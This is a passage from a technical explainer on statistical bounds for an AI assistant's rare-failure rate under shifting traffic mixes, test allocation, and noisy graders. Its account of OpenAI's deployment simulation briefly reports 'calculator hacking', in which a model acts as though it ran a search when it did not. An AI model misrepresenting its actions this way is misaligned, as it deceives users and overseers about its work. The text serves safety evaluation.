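A ball on requests also needs a very large budget to include realistic changes in the mix. Suppose chemistry grows from 0.5% to 4% of traffic, and a typical chemistry question differs by twenty words from the request it replaces. Including this change takes a budget of 0.7 changed words per request on average. If failing requests are ten words away from ordinary ones, that budget would also allow a mix in which 7% of all requests fail, or 70,000 per million, although the growth in chemistry raises the rate to only 8.7 per million. The developer would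 also have to know how far ordinary requests are from failing ones, which is hard to establish when failures are rare and the possible requests are practically endless.

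## Choosing how large the set should be

Every ambiguity set needs a size, whether the developer expresses it as a cap, a radius or a transport budget. The radius of 0.040 in the running example came from a single observed change on Claude.ai, and the next change could be larger.

A radius can cover both sampling error, which arises because the developer estimates the reference mix from a limited number of requests, and drift, which is a real change in the mix after the developer has measured it. Standard formulas give radii for sampling error, but the decision to deploy depends mostly on drift.

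### A radius for sampling error

Suppose the developer sorts a million logged requests into five categories. If the requests are independent draws from one mix, the KL divergence between the measured and true mixes, multiplied by twice the number of requests, roughly follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of categories). A draw from that distribution is below 9.49 with 95% probability, so the usual 95% radius is

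9.49 / (2 × 1,000,000) = 0.0000047

The change in Claude.ai's traffic mix from November to February had a KL divergence of 0.021, about 4,500 times the sampling radius. In the running example, using the sampling radius raises the worst-case rate only from 1.71 to 1.75 per million.

A stricter calculation gives a radius of 0.000072, which is still about 300 times smaller than the Claude.ai change. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, 2026) uses the fact that n requests can produce at most (n + 1)^K different lists of category totals. Each list has a probability of at most e^(−n × KL), where KL is its divergence from the true mix. The chance that the measured mix lies further than ρ from the true one is therefore at most (n + 1)^K × e^(−nρ), for any sample size. The radius is the value of ρ that makes this bound equal 5%.

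Logging more requests shrinks the sampling radius but has no effect on drift. The sampling radius is useful mainly when the log is short. With a pilot log of 10,000 requests, only about 50 of them on chemistry, it would raise the worst-case rate to about 2.1 per million.

### Using past changes to predict the next one

A developer with enough history can estimate drift in four steps:

1. Choose the forecast horizon, which is the time from measuring the reference mix to the last day on which the bound has to hold.
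2. Choose the period over which to average the mix, such as a day or a month.
3. Find pairs of past periods that are one horizon apart. For each pair, calculate the divergence of the later mix from the earlier one and the share ratio of every category.
4. Use a high quantile of the divergences as the radius, and a high quantile of the share ratios as the cap.

If the bound has to hold throughout the horizon, step 3 should use the largest divergence reached at any point within it.

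The number of past changes limits how high the quantile can be. Suppose the developer has recorded 19 changes and uses the largest as the radius. If the 19 past changes and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, each of the 20 has the same chance of being the largest. The next change has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the earlier ones, so the radius covers it with 95% probability. With m past changes, the largest covers the next with probability m / (m + 1).

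| Probability of covering the next change | Past changes needed | Years of history for a three-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 19 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 99 | 24.75 |

By this reasoning, a radius based only on the Claude.ai change has a 50% chance of being too small for the next change of the same kind. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so even its full history contains only 15 separate three-month changes. A developer who sets both a radius and a cap this way, each to hold with 95% probability, faces up to a 10% chance that the next change exceeds at least one of them.

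Overlapping windows don't solve the shortage. A year of weekly logs contains 39 pairs of weeks that are 13 weeks apart, but only three of those pairs can be chosen without overlap. Neighbouring windows share 12 of their 13 weeks, so a single unusual event shows up in many of them.

Product launches also break exchangeability, because changes before a launch may be a poor guide to the change it causes. Opening the service in a new country could do the same. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* found much larger differences between prompts from different regions than between prompts from different months. The developer can look for similar past launches, but will rarely find 19.

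A developer with a short history may want to extrapolate from monthly changes to a year. For small changes, chi-square grows with the square of the change in shares. The yearly chi-square is therefore about 12 times the monthly one if the monthly changes are independent, but 144 times if traffic keeps moving in the same direction at the same speed. A few months of data can't reliably distinguish between these cases.

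### Research on calibrated radii

The argument from ranks is the basis of *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that use past errors to build prediction sets with a known chance of containing the right answer. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) shows that the standard method fails easily when data shift. The researchers reweighted the test data in nine regression datasets along the direction in which the inputs already varied most. Intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes often contained fewer, and sometimes far fewer.

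They respond by requiring the prediction sets to work for every distribution in an f-divergence ball. With a chi-square radius of ρ, sets that contain the right answer for a fraction β of the original cases do so for at least β − √(ρβ(1 − β)) of the shifted cases. To guarantee 95% at a radius of 0.040, the sets must contain the right answer for 97.9% of the original cases. If the actual chi-square were 0.16, four times the radius, the guarantee would drop only to 92%. A bound on rare failures is more sensitive to such an error. In the running example, the same increase in chi-square raises the worst-case rate from 4.5 to 7.4 per million.

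Cauchois and colleagues also propose a method, which they describe as heuristic, for estimating a plausible radius. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) notes that in their setting, no data are available to estimate the size of the shift. Its method instead adapts predictions as new data arrive. A developer could do something similar after release by enlarging the ambiguity set whenever a new week's mix falls outside it, but this can't inform the decision to release.

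The developer has data on past shifts in the traffic mix. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) distinguishes shifts in inputs, which can often be observed and estimated, from shifts in outcomes for given inputs, which can't be identified from the inputs alone. Similarly, the developer can use logs to measure how the category shares have changed, but a radius based on those changes doesn't allow for shifts within categories.

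Several papers from 2026 calibrate the radius more directly. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) treats the future distribution as random rather than as a fixed quantity to estimate, and constructs a set that contains it with a guaranteed probability. This is the right guarantee when the distribution drifts. The method needs only past outcomes, not estimates of the past distributions.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) presents a method that predicts the radius from features known in advance, then adds a margin based on how far earlier predictions fell short. A developer could use this to set a larger radius before the start of a school year. But the guarantee requires exchangeable cases, such as independently simulated environments. Traffic logs are chronological, and according to the paper, putting observations from a chronological sequence into separate groups doesn't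 make them exchangeable.

A learned radius can cover fewer errors than intended. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a model to predict a radius that would cover 90% of forecast errors for 20 American stocks. Over 515 later trading days, it covered only about 76%. Guo attributes the gap to choices that favoured investment performance and a small radius. However, coverage was no higher when Guo removed either the penalty on large radii or the final training for performance, so a change in the market is at least as plausible an explanation. Guo suggests a conformal correction for users who need strict coverage, but its usual guarantee wouldn't apply to prices in date order.

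A radius can also be too large because the set has the wrong shape. Suppose everyday questions and writing once swapped shares. The swap barely changes the overall failure rate, but it has a chi-square of 0.21. If the developer uses 0.21 as the radius, the worst case moves traffic to chemistry instead, and the rate reaches 8.3. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) addresses this problem by using held-out data to reshape the set. Its guarantee assumes held-out cases are independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover drift either.

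A simpler method is to apply today's category failure rates to the past mixes and record how much the overall rate would have changed each time. The rule about 19 changes then applies to this single number, and no divergence is needed. However, the resulting bound reflects only the directions in which traffic has already moved, so if chemistry traffic has never surged, the bound does not account for a surge.

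### When there is no usable history

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests choosing a radius from prior knowledge, estimating it from extra validation data, or varying it to see how the result changes. Varying the radius is also the first step in working backwards from the decision to a set size.

The paper also considers a set in which most of the distribution can move only a limited distance, but a small fraction can move anywhere. That fraction could represent the users a new feature attracts. In the running example, letting 1% of traffic move anywhere, in addition to a chi-square change of 0.040, raises the worst-case rate from 4.5 to about 6.5 per million.

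*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* derives a transport budget from expert judgement. The expert estimates the probability q that a feature with K possible values stays the same, and the transport cost of changing it is ln(q(K − 1) / (1 − q)). The budget is −ln θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and sets the level of caution. In the running example, if a request stays in its category with probability 0.93, each move has a transport cost of 3.97. With θ = 0.9, 2.7% of traffic can change category and the worst-case rate is 7.0 per million. With θ = 0.5, 17% can change category and the rate is 37 per million. The method makes the transport costs easier to justify, but the worst-case rate still depends mostly on θ, which nobody can observe.

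### How much traffic has changed

Published usage data give some idea of realistic radii. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. This weekly change has a chi-square more than twice that of the November to February change.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of use, and technical help fell from 12% to around 5%. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24% and multimedia from 2% to just over 7%, while practical guidance stayed at about 29%. By subtraction, everything else rose from 7% to 11%. In a separate classification, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

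| Change | Number of categories | Total variation | Chi-square | KL | Largest share ratio | Worst-case rate in the running example at this chi-square (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, November to February | 3 | 0.07 | 0.040 | 0.021 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Claude, weekday to weekend | 2 | 0.15 | 0.099 | 0.047 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| ChatGPT, work and non-work, one year | 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.084 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
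| ChatGPT, topics, one year | 6 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.126 | 3.5 | 9.5 |

The divergences are calculated from rounded shares. Multimedia contributes about 0.125 of the 0.30 in the last row, and that contribution is especially uncertain because multimedia's starting share was only about 2%. Even so, a year of ordinary change in ChatGPT's traffic mix would bring the worst-case rate in the running example close to the limit of 10. With the KL radius from the same row, the worst-case rate would be 15.0.

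Some of the growth in multimedia followed the launch of new image-generation features in ChatGPT in April 2025. Multimedia's share spiked that month and stayed higher afterwards. But a mix can also change without a launch or an influx of new users. Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift away from work came mainly from existing groups of users changing what they did. They suggest that technical help may have lost share because programming moved to OpenAI's API and coding tools. If so, programming's share would have risen on those products.

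The averaging period has a large effect on these figures. The weekend swing doesn't affect a bound on weekly failures, because every week contains a weekend. It does matter if the developer needs to limit the failure rate on each day, and separate reference mixes for weekdays and weekends would then allow a smaller radius.

Short surges in small categories can be much larger. According to Anthropic, tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. A category whose share is eight times its normal level for two days of a 30-day month, and normal on the other days, averages only about 1.5 times normal for the month. In the running example, if chemistry surged this way, the overall failure rate would be 8.7 per million on each of the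 two days but 2.2 per million for the month.

### Why coarse categories understate drift

A developer can't simply copy a radius from one of these studies, because merging categories can only lower an f-divergence or leave it unchanged. To see why, take two categories a and b with share ratios r_a and r_b. The share ratio of the merged category is the average of the two, weighted by their reference shares:

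r = (w0_a r_a + w0_b r_b) / (w0_a + w0_b)

The cost function f is convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values:

(w0_a + w0_b) f(r) ≤ w0_a f(r_a) + w0_b f(r_b)

The left side is the merged category's contribution to the divergence, and the right side is the sum of the two original categories' contributions. The other categories' contributions don't change, so the total can't rise. Repeating the argument covers any number of merges. The two sides are equal when both categories grow or shrink by the same factor.

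Merging categories can reduce the measured divergence to zero even when traffic has shifted. Suppose chemistry rises from 0.5% to 4% of traffic, with all the extra share coming from everyday questions. With five categories, the chi-square divergence is 0.25. If the developer had merged chemistry with everyday questions, the divergence would be zero because their combined share would still be 50.5%.

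No correction factor can recover the missing divergence, because it can't be calculated from the coarse shares. The six ChatGPT topics above combine 24 finer categories, so the chi-square of 0.30 probably underestimates the divergence for the full list. A developer needs to sort the old logs into the same categories that the bound uses, with the same classifier, or the comparison will mix real drift with changes in labelling.

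Very fine categories have the opposite problem, because sampling noise alone produces a divergence. With 1,000 categories and 100,000 requests in each period, two samples from an unchanged mix would differ by a chi-square of about 0.02, which is half the radius of 0.040.

### Separate caps for small categories

Even with the right categories, a radius based on typical changes in the whole mix may exclude a surge in a small one. If a category with reference share s grows by a factor r and the others shrink in proportion, the chi-square is s(r − 1)² / (1 − s). For an eightfold surge in chemistry, this is

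0.005 × 7² / 0.995 = 0.25

The mix is therefore far outside a ball of radius 0.040. Its KL divergence is 0.049, so it is also outside the KL ball of radius 0.021. Its total variation is only 0.035, so the ball of radius 0.07 contains it, but that ball also contains mixes in which chemistry grows fifteenfold.

The formula also gives the most that each category could grow at a given radius.

| Traffic category | Largest share ratio at chi-square 0.040 | Largest share ratio at chi-square 0.25 |
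|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Writing | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Coding | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Health | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Laboratory chemistry | 3.8 | 8.1 |

Raising the radius to 0.25 includes the surge in chemistry, but it also allows writing to grow from 30% to 53% of traffic and a category with a 0.005% share to grow about 70-fold. These limits come from the chi-square formula, not from evidence about how much the categories change. For small categories, the developer can set a separate cap on each share ratio, based on evidence about that category.

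Large surges are rare, so such caps are hard to estimate from one category's history, but the developer can compare the category with similar ones. If chemistry is exchangeable with 19 other small topics, the chance that it grows more than all of them over the next period is 1 in 20. Exchangeability is debatable, because the other topics may not attract people trying to misuse the system. The developer would also have to set the cap from past growth, and so would still need a comparable history.

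The tax surge shows that an eightfold increase is possible, but it doesn't establish that eight is the right cap for chemistry. Taxes have a legal deadline, and Anthropic presumably chose the example because the surge was striking. The comparison is with May, after the deadline had passed, so it may also exaggerate the increase over the days just before the surge. But a deliberate campaign to extract dangerous instructions wouldn't have to follow any seasonal pattern.

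### Evidence from simulated deployments

In their deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI directly measured how much a change in traffic alters failure rates. They used the method that Sheahan and Carroll applied to WildChat, but had the new model reply to users' messages from ChatGPT conversations with an older model. After release, they compared the predicted and actual rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

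In the summary of OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction error is 1.5-fold. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

A forecast can be wrong because users send different conversations or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real system. To separate the two causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment:

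- The difference between its simulated rates on the old and new conversations measures the effect of the change in traffic.
- The difference between its simulated and actual rates on the new conversations measures the fidelity of the simulation.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation's imperfect fidelity. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for any of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The 21-fold error is therefore not evidence that traffic can change a failure rate by that much, and using it to choose the size of an ambiguity set would mistake a fault in the test system for drift.

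A developer can check a radius against the factor of 2.5. In the running example, a 2.5-fold increase would raise the overall rate from 1.71 to 4.3 per million. Allowing this takes a chi-square radius of at least 0.033, so the radius of 0.040 narrowly passes. The comparison favors the radius in one respect, because the simulation used whole conversations and its measured effect therefore includes shifts within any categories a developer might draw, as well as changes in their shares.

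There are several reasons to allow for more than a 2.5-fold increase. The study covers only one change in traffic, between conversations from December 2025 and January 2026 and conversations from two weeks in March. The study measured all 20 kinds of misbehaviour over that same change, so they don't count as 20 separate changes. The data also exclude API and enterprise traffic, where a single large customer could alter the mix. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show robustness to a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

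Rare failures might also be more sensitive to a change in traffic, because they can be concentrated in a small category. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million. The reference rate in the running example, 1.71 per million, is already below that limit.

Failure rates also kept changing after each release. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. The researchers note that system prompt updates and other adjustments could explain part of the weekly variation. Still, a developer who compares traffic only at release dates could miss much of the drift. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations as the reference, which shortens the horizon and should allow a smaller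 radius.

For the running example, a cautious set for the coming year might cap chemistry at eight times its reference share and let the mix of the other four categories change by a chi-square of 0.30, as the ChatGPT topics did. With that cap, increasing the chi-square radius for the other four from 0.040 to 0.30 raises the worst-case rate by only 0.7 per million, from 9.1 to 9.8. Raising the chemistry cap from eightfold to ninefold adds 1.0 per million and takes the rate above the limit.

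## Allowing for error in the category failure rates

The calculations so far treat the five category failure rates as known. In practice a developer estimates them from tests, and the estimates are poor when failures are rare. Suppose a million tests follow the reference mix. Only 5,000 concern chemistry, so at 200 failures per million the developer should expect one chemistry failure. The chance of seeing none is e^(−1), or 37%, and the measured chemistry rate is then zero. The chance that no test in any category fails is e^(−1.71), or 18%. The calculated worst-case rate is then also zero, even if the ambiguity set contains every mix and the correct answer is 200 per million.

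Errors in the measured rates can also make the calculated worst-case rate too high. Suppose instead that all five categories fail 10 times per million and that each gets 200,000 tests. Each category then produces two failures on average, but the highest of the five counts averages 3.7, so the highest measured rate averages about 19 per million. The worst-case calculation puts more weight on categories whose measured rates are too high by chance. It therefore overestimates the worst-case rate on average, even though each category's measured rate is correct on average.

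Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that when someone picks the best of several noisy candidates, the overstatement is proportional to the fraction of the measured variation that is noise. According to *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), many common measures of performance gaps between groups have a similar bias, which matters most when some groups are small. On one real dataset, gaps that had looked statistically significant no longer did after a correction. The chi-square formula has the same problem because it uses the standard deviation of the category failure rates, which noise inflates.

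### A separate limit for each category

An *upper confidence limit* is calculated from the test results by a rule that rarely gives a value below the true rate. A 95% limit falls below the true rate in at most 5% of repetitions of the tests. If a category fails with probability p, then n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). This upper bound equals 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. After n tests without a failure, the 95% limit is therefore about 3/n.

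With five such limits, the chance that at least one is too low could reach almost 25%. The simplest fix is to allow each category an error probability of 1%, which keeps that chance to at most 5%. With no failures, the limit for category k becomes ln(100)/n_k, or about 4.6/n_k. If none of the limits is too low, replacing the rates with the limits gives an upper bound on the overall failure rate for every mix at once, because shares can't be negative.

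After a million tests that follow the reference mix and produce no failures, the limits range from 9.2 per million for everyday questions to 921 per million for chemistry. At the reference mix, each category contributes 4.6 per million, for a total of 23 per million. A developer who treated the tests as a single pool would get a limit of 3 per million. The separate limits give a much higher total because they allow all five rates to be at their limits at once. In that case, the developer would expect about 23 failures, and the chance of seeing none would be one in ten billion.

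### A joint bound when no test fails

A tighter bound excludes such combinations. If the tests are independent, the chance that none fails in any category is at most

e^(−(n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2 + … + n_K p_K))

The exponent contains the expected number of failures over all the tests. The developer keeps only those combinations of rates for which it is at most ln 20, or about 3. For any mix w, the overall failure rate is then

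p(w) = the sum of (w_k / n_k) × n_k p_k ≤ 3 × the largest w_k / n_k

The inequality holds because the expected failures n_k p_k add up to at most 3, and each is multiplied by w_k / n_k, which is at most the largest such ratio. The overall failure rate is highest when all three expected failures are in the category with the largest w_k / n_k. This is possible as long as that category has at least three tests, since its failure rate, 3 / n_k, can't exceed 1.

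To prove that the bound has the promised coverage, consider the true rates:

- If the true expected number of failures is at most ln 20, the bound is correct for every mix, whatever the tests show.
- If it is more than ln 20, the chance of a result without failures is below 5%, so the developer states a false bound less than 5% of the time.

The 5% is how often the procedure leads to a false claim. The probability that the bound is false once the developer has seen no failures is a different quantity, because it also depends on how safe the system seemed beforehand.

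When the tests follow the reference mix, n_k is the total number of tests times w0_k. With a million tests, the bound is the largest share ratio that the ambiguity set allows, multiplied by 3 per million.

| Ambiguity set | Largest share ratio | Bound from separate limits (per million) | Joint bound (per million) | Worst-case rate in the running example if the rates were known (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
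| Reference mix only | 1 | 23 | 3.0 | 1.71 |
| Cap of 2 on every category | 2 | 37 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Chi-square 0.040 | 3.8 | 36 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Every mix | 200 | 921 | 600 | 200 |

The only feature of the ambiguity set that affects the joint bound is the largest share of traffic each category can reach. When no tests fail, the developer has no evidence about which category is most dangerous, and the bound is calculated as if it were the one with the fewest tests relative to its largest possible share.

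Both bounds require independent tests. If the 5,000 chemistry tests were 50 prompts run 100 times each, and failure depended mostly on the prompt, they would provide little more evidence about the category than 50 tests.

### The same problem in nuclear protection systems

Bishop and Povyakalo derived this bound in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2017) for computers that shut down nuclear reactors. These computers must respond to several classes of emergency, whose frequencies in operation may differ from those in the tests. At Britain's Sizewell B power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of one in a thousand.

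Bishop and Povyakalo describe the effect of a different mix as a loss of relevant tests. If the largest share ratio is S, N tests give the same bound as N/S tests that match the new mix. Under the chi-square ball in the table, a million tests give the same bound as about 262,000 matching tests.

Their worked example has 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five classes, with six tests in the smallest. When the operating mix matches the tests, the 95% bound is 0.001. If the smallest class then grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of emergencies, its share ratio is 51 and the bound rises to 0.051. The exact bound is 0.040, which the exponential formula overstates because the class has only six tests. For the 5,000 chemistry tests in the running example, the same approximation changes the answer by only about 0.03%.

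Adding 300 tests (a tenth of the original total) of the smallest class lowers the bound after such a shift to 0.0022. Adding 300 tests of every class keeps the bound at the original 0.001 for any growth of up to ten percentage points.

They also reject an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which in effect multiplies ln 20 by a weighted average of the ratios w_k / n_k instead of the largest one. In the worked example, the formula gives about 0.006, far below the exact 0.040. (The paper prints 0.0021, apparently without the factor ln 20.) Averaging is unsafe because all the remaining risk could lie in a class the engineers hardly tested.

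### How to divide the tests between categories

Let m_k be the largest share that category k can reach in the ambiguity set. The joint bound is 3 times the largest m_k / n_k, so the best division of N tests makes all these ratios equal. To see why, call the largest ratio t. Then n_k ≥ m_k / t for every category, and adding these up gives N ≥ (m_1 + … + m_K) / t. The ratio t therefore can't be lower than (m_1 + … + m_K) / N. It reaches this value when the number of tests in each category is proportional to m_k, which gives

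lowest joint bound = 3 × (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_K) / N

| Ambiguity set | Bound if a million tests follow the reference mix (per million) | Bound with the best division (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference mix only | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cap of 2 on every category | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Chi-square 0.040 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Chemistry at most 4%, other four within chi-square 0.30 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Every mix | 600 | 15 |

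For the set of all mixes, any category can make up 100% of traffic, so each gets 200,000 tests. This lowers the worst-case bound from 600 to 15 failures per million, but raises the bound at the reference mix from 3.0 to 7.5 per million because everyday questions get fewer tests than before.

For the chi-square ball, moving fewer than 5% of the tests cuts the bound by almost two thirds. Chemistry gets about 14,500 tests instead of 5,000, and health gets about 65,500 instead of 45,000, with most of the extra tests taken from everyday questions. Under a cap of 2, any category's share of traffic can double, so dividing the tests according to the reference mix is already best.

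By the same formula, a bound of t requires 3 × m_k / t tests without a failure in each category k. A bound of 10 per million over all mixes would take 300,000 tests in each category, or 1.5 million in total.

The smaller upper bounds apply only if no test fails, and better tests make failures more likely. With the best division for the chi-square ball, the assistant in the running example would fail about 3.8 times on average. It would have about a 2% chance of passing every test, which would lead to the false claim that its worst-case rate is at most 3.9, when the true rate is 4.5. With 200,000 tests in each category, chemistry alone would produce about 40 failures.

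### When some tests fail

Suppose the million tests follow the reference mix and produce one failure in chemistry and one in health. The developer can still calculate a separate limit for each category. The 99% limit is about 6.6/n_k for a category with one failure, compared with 4.6/n_k for a category with none.

The joint bound also extends to tests in which some failures occurred. When failures are rare, their total count approximately follows a Poisson distribution. After two failures in total, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 6.3, which replaces the 3 in the bound. This limit depends only on the total, so two failures among everyday questions would give the same bound as two in chemistry.

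Epidemiologists have a sharper method for a similar problem. An age-adjusted death rate weights the rate in each age group by a standard population, just as p(w) weights category failure rates by a mix. Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, base a limit on the gamma distribution. Write a_k = w_k / n_k, let x_k be the number of failures in category k, and let a be the largest a_k. The upper limit is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution with

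- mean: the sum of a_k x_k, plus a
- variance: the sum of a_k² x_k, plus a²

The added terms act like one extra failure in the category where a failure would count most. With no failures, the limit reduces to 3a, the joint bound. The method is exact when the tests follow the mix and is otherwise an approximation, which was conservative in simulations.

| Method, for chemistry at 4% and the others reduced in proportion | Result after the two failures (per million) |
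|---|---|
| Measured rates, with no allowance for error | 9.0 |
| Gamma limit | 39 |
| Joint bound from the total count | 50 |
| Separate limits | 73 |

The actual rate for this mix is 8.7, so the measured rates happen to give nearly the right answer, but the developer can't know that from one chemistry failure.

The gamma limit applies to one mix chosen in advance. To cover a whole ambiguity set, the developer can calculate the limit for every mix in the set and take the highest. This needs no further correction for the number of mixes. The true worst mix is fixed, though unknown, because it depends on the true failure rates and not on the test results. The limit for that mix has a 95% probability of being at or above the mix's true failure rate, and the highest limit is at least as high.

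If the developer expects several failures, the variance of the estimate for a given mix is lowest when the number of tests in each category is proportional to w_k × √p_k. With chemistry at 4%, about half of all tests should be on chemistry. This division requires a rough idea of the failure rates beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot.

For attributes without natural boundaries, Li and colleagues pair their corrected estimate with a confidence bound that relies on a normal approximation. When no test fails, the estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero, so their bound is also zero and gives no protection in the case where the joint bound is most useful.

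### Rates extrapolated from a tail model

Some rates are too low to measure with any affordable number of tests, such as those below the detection floor in OpenAI's simulations. Jones and colleagues try to predict them from near misses. A query that hasn't yet produced a dangerous answer may still have a small chance of doing so, and that chance can be estimated by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular one. Their method has four steps:

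1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back to probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Suppose that one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least one in 10,000. The line implies that one in 10,000 has a failure probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7%. Averaging over all queries gives a category failure rate of about 1.3 per million, more than 90% of which comes from the one in 1,000 queries most likely to fail. A test with 1,000 queries would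 contain about one of those, so the estimated rate would depend almost entirely on the extrapolation.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler model, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, predicted too low a value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten.

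A category failure rate is an average over queries, so the researchers' forecasts of the chance of at least one failure are more relevant. With 1,000 test queries, those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, based on their average error on a logarithmic scale. The researchers give no uncertainty estimates and note that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. They also assume deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

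A tenfold error in the chemistry rate would have these effects in the running example:

| Estimated chemistry rate (per million) | Reference mix | Chemistry at 4% | Worst case, chi-square 0.040 | Every mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (ten times too low) | 0.81 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 200 (correct) | 1.71 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 200 |
| 2,000 (ten times too high) | 10.7 | 81 | 39 | 2,000 |

For a fixed mix, overestimating a category's failure rate tenfold adds nine times that category's contribution to the overall rate. The same error would raise the chi-square worst case from 4.5 to only 5.0 for everyday questions, but to 10.7 for health. A developer can therefore use rough extrapolations for the safest categories, but an error in the chemistry rate carries over almost in full to the worst case.

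Multiplying an extrapolated rate by ten doesn't give a 95% limit, since 28% of the forecasts of the highest probability were off by more than a factor of ten in either direction. An extrapolation is better suited to planning, such as deciding which category needs more tests. The limit from the tests doesn't depend on the tail model, so the developer can still use it if the extrapolation is wrong.

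### Estimating small rates with fewer tests

Estimating a failure rate of 10 per million with a standard error of 1 per million takes about ten million ordinary tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reduces this number by focusing the tests on the inputs most likely to fail. The method starts with random inputs and, over ten rounds, shifts the sampling towards inputs similar to those that failed. It then corrects for the unequal sampling by weighting each failure by P/Q, where P is the input's probability in the original distribution and Q is its probability in the new one.

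The researchers tried this on school mathematics problems built from templates, with about 100,000 versions of each template. For one model and template, 82% of the failures involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. Many of the other reductions were by a factor of between one and five, and there was almost no reduction when failures were spread widely over the inputs.

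A developer might not achieve even these gains on a new problem. The researchers kept only settings whose confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. They checked this against a billion resampled results, a reference the developer doesn't have. Calculating the weights also requires the probabilities P, which are known for a template but not for real chemistry questions.

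The method can miss a whole group of failing inputs, so the researchers draw a fixed fraction of the final sample, between 10% and 50%, from the original distribution. At 10%, a final sample of 100,000 tests includes only 10,000 of these ordinary tests. A missed group could then cause up to about 300 failures per million before the ordinary tests had a 95% chance of revealing it. When a million tests of a template produced no failures, the researchers used an exact limit of the same kind as 3/n, which was 5.3 per million at their stricter confidence level.

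### Automated graders

All these calculations assume that the developer recognizes every failure. This is relatively easy for a reactor protection system, which should shut the reactor down in every simulated emergency. A million chatbot replies are too many for people to read, so developers usually have another language model grade them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the rate at which a grader flags replies to the true failure rate p:

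flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

The false positive rate, FPR, is the chance that the grader flags an acceptable reply, and the true positive rate, TPR, is the chance that it flags a real failure. If the FPR is 0.1% and the TPR is 90%, the grader flags about 1,000 everyday replies per million and 1,180 chemistry replies per million. The failure rate is 2,000 times higher for chemistry than for everyday replies, but the flag rate is only 18% higher. At the reference mix, only about one flag in 650 is a real failure.

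The developer could estimate the FPR from replies that people have labelled and subtract it. But with 10,000 labelled acceptable replies, the estimate would have a standard error of about 316 per million, far more than the limit of 10 per million on the overall rate. Reducing the standard error to 1 per million would take a billion labels.

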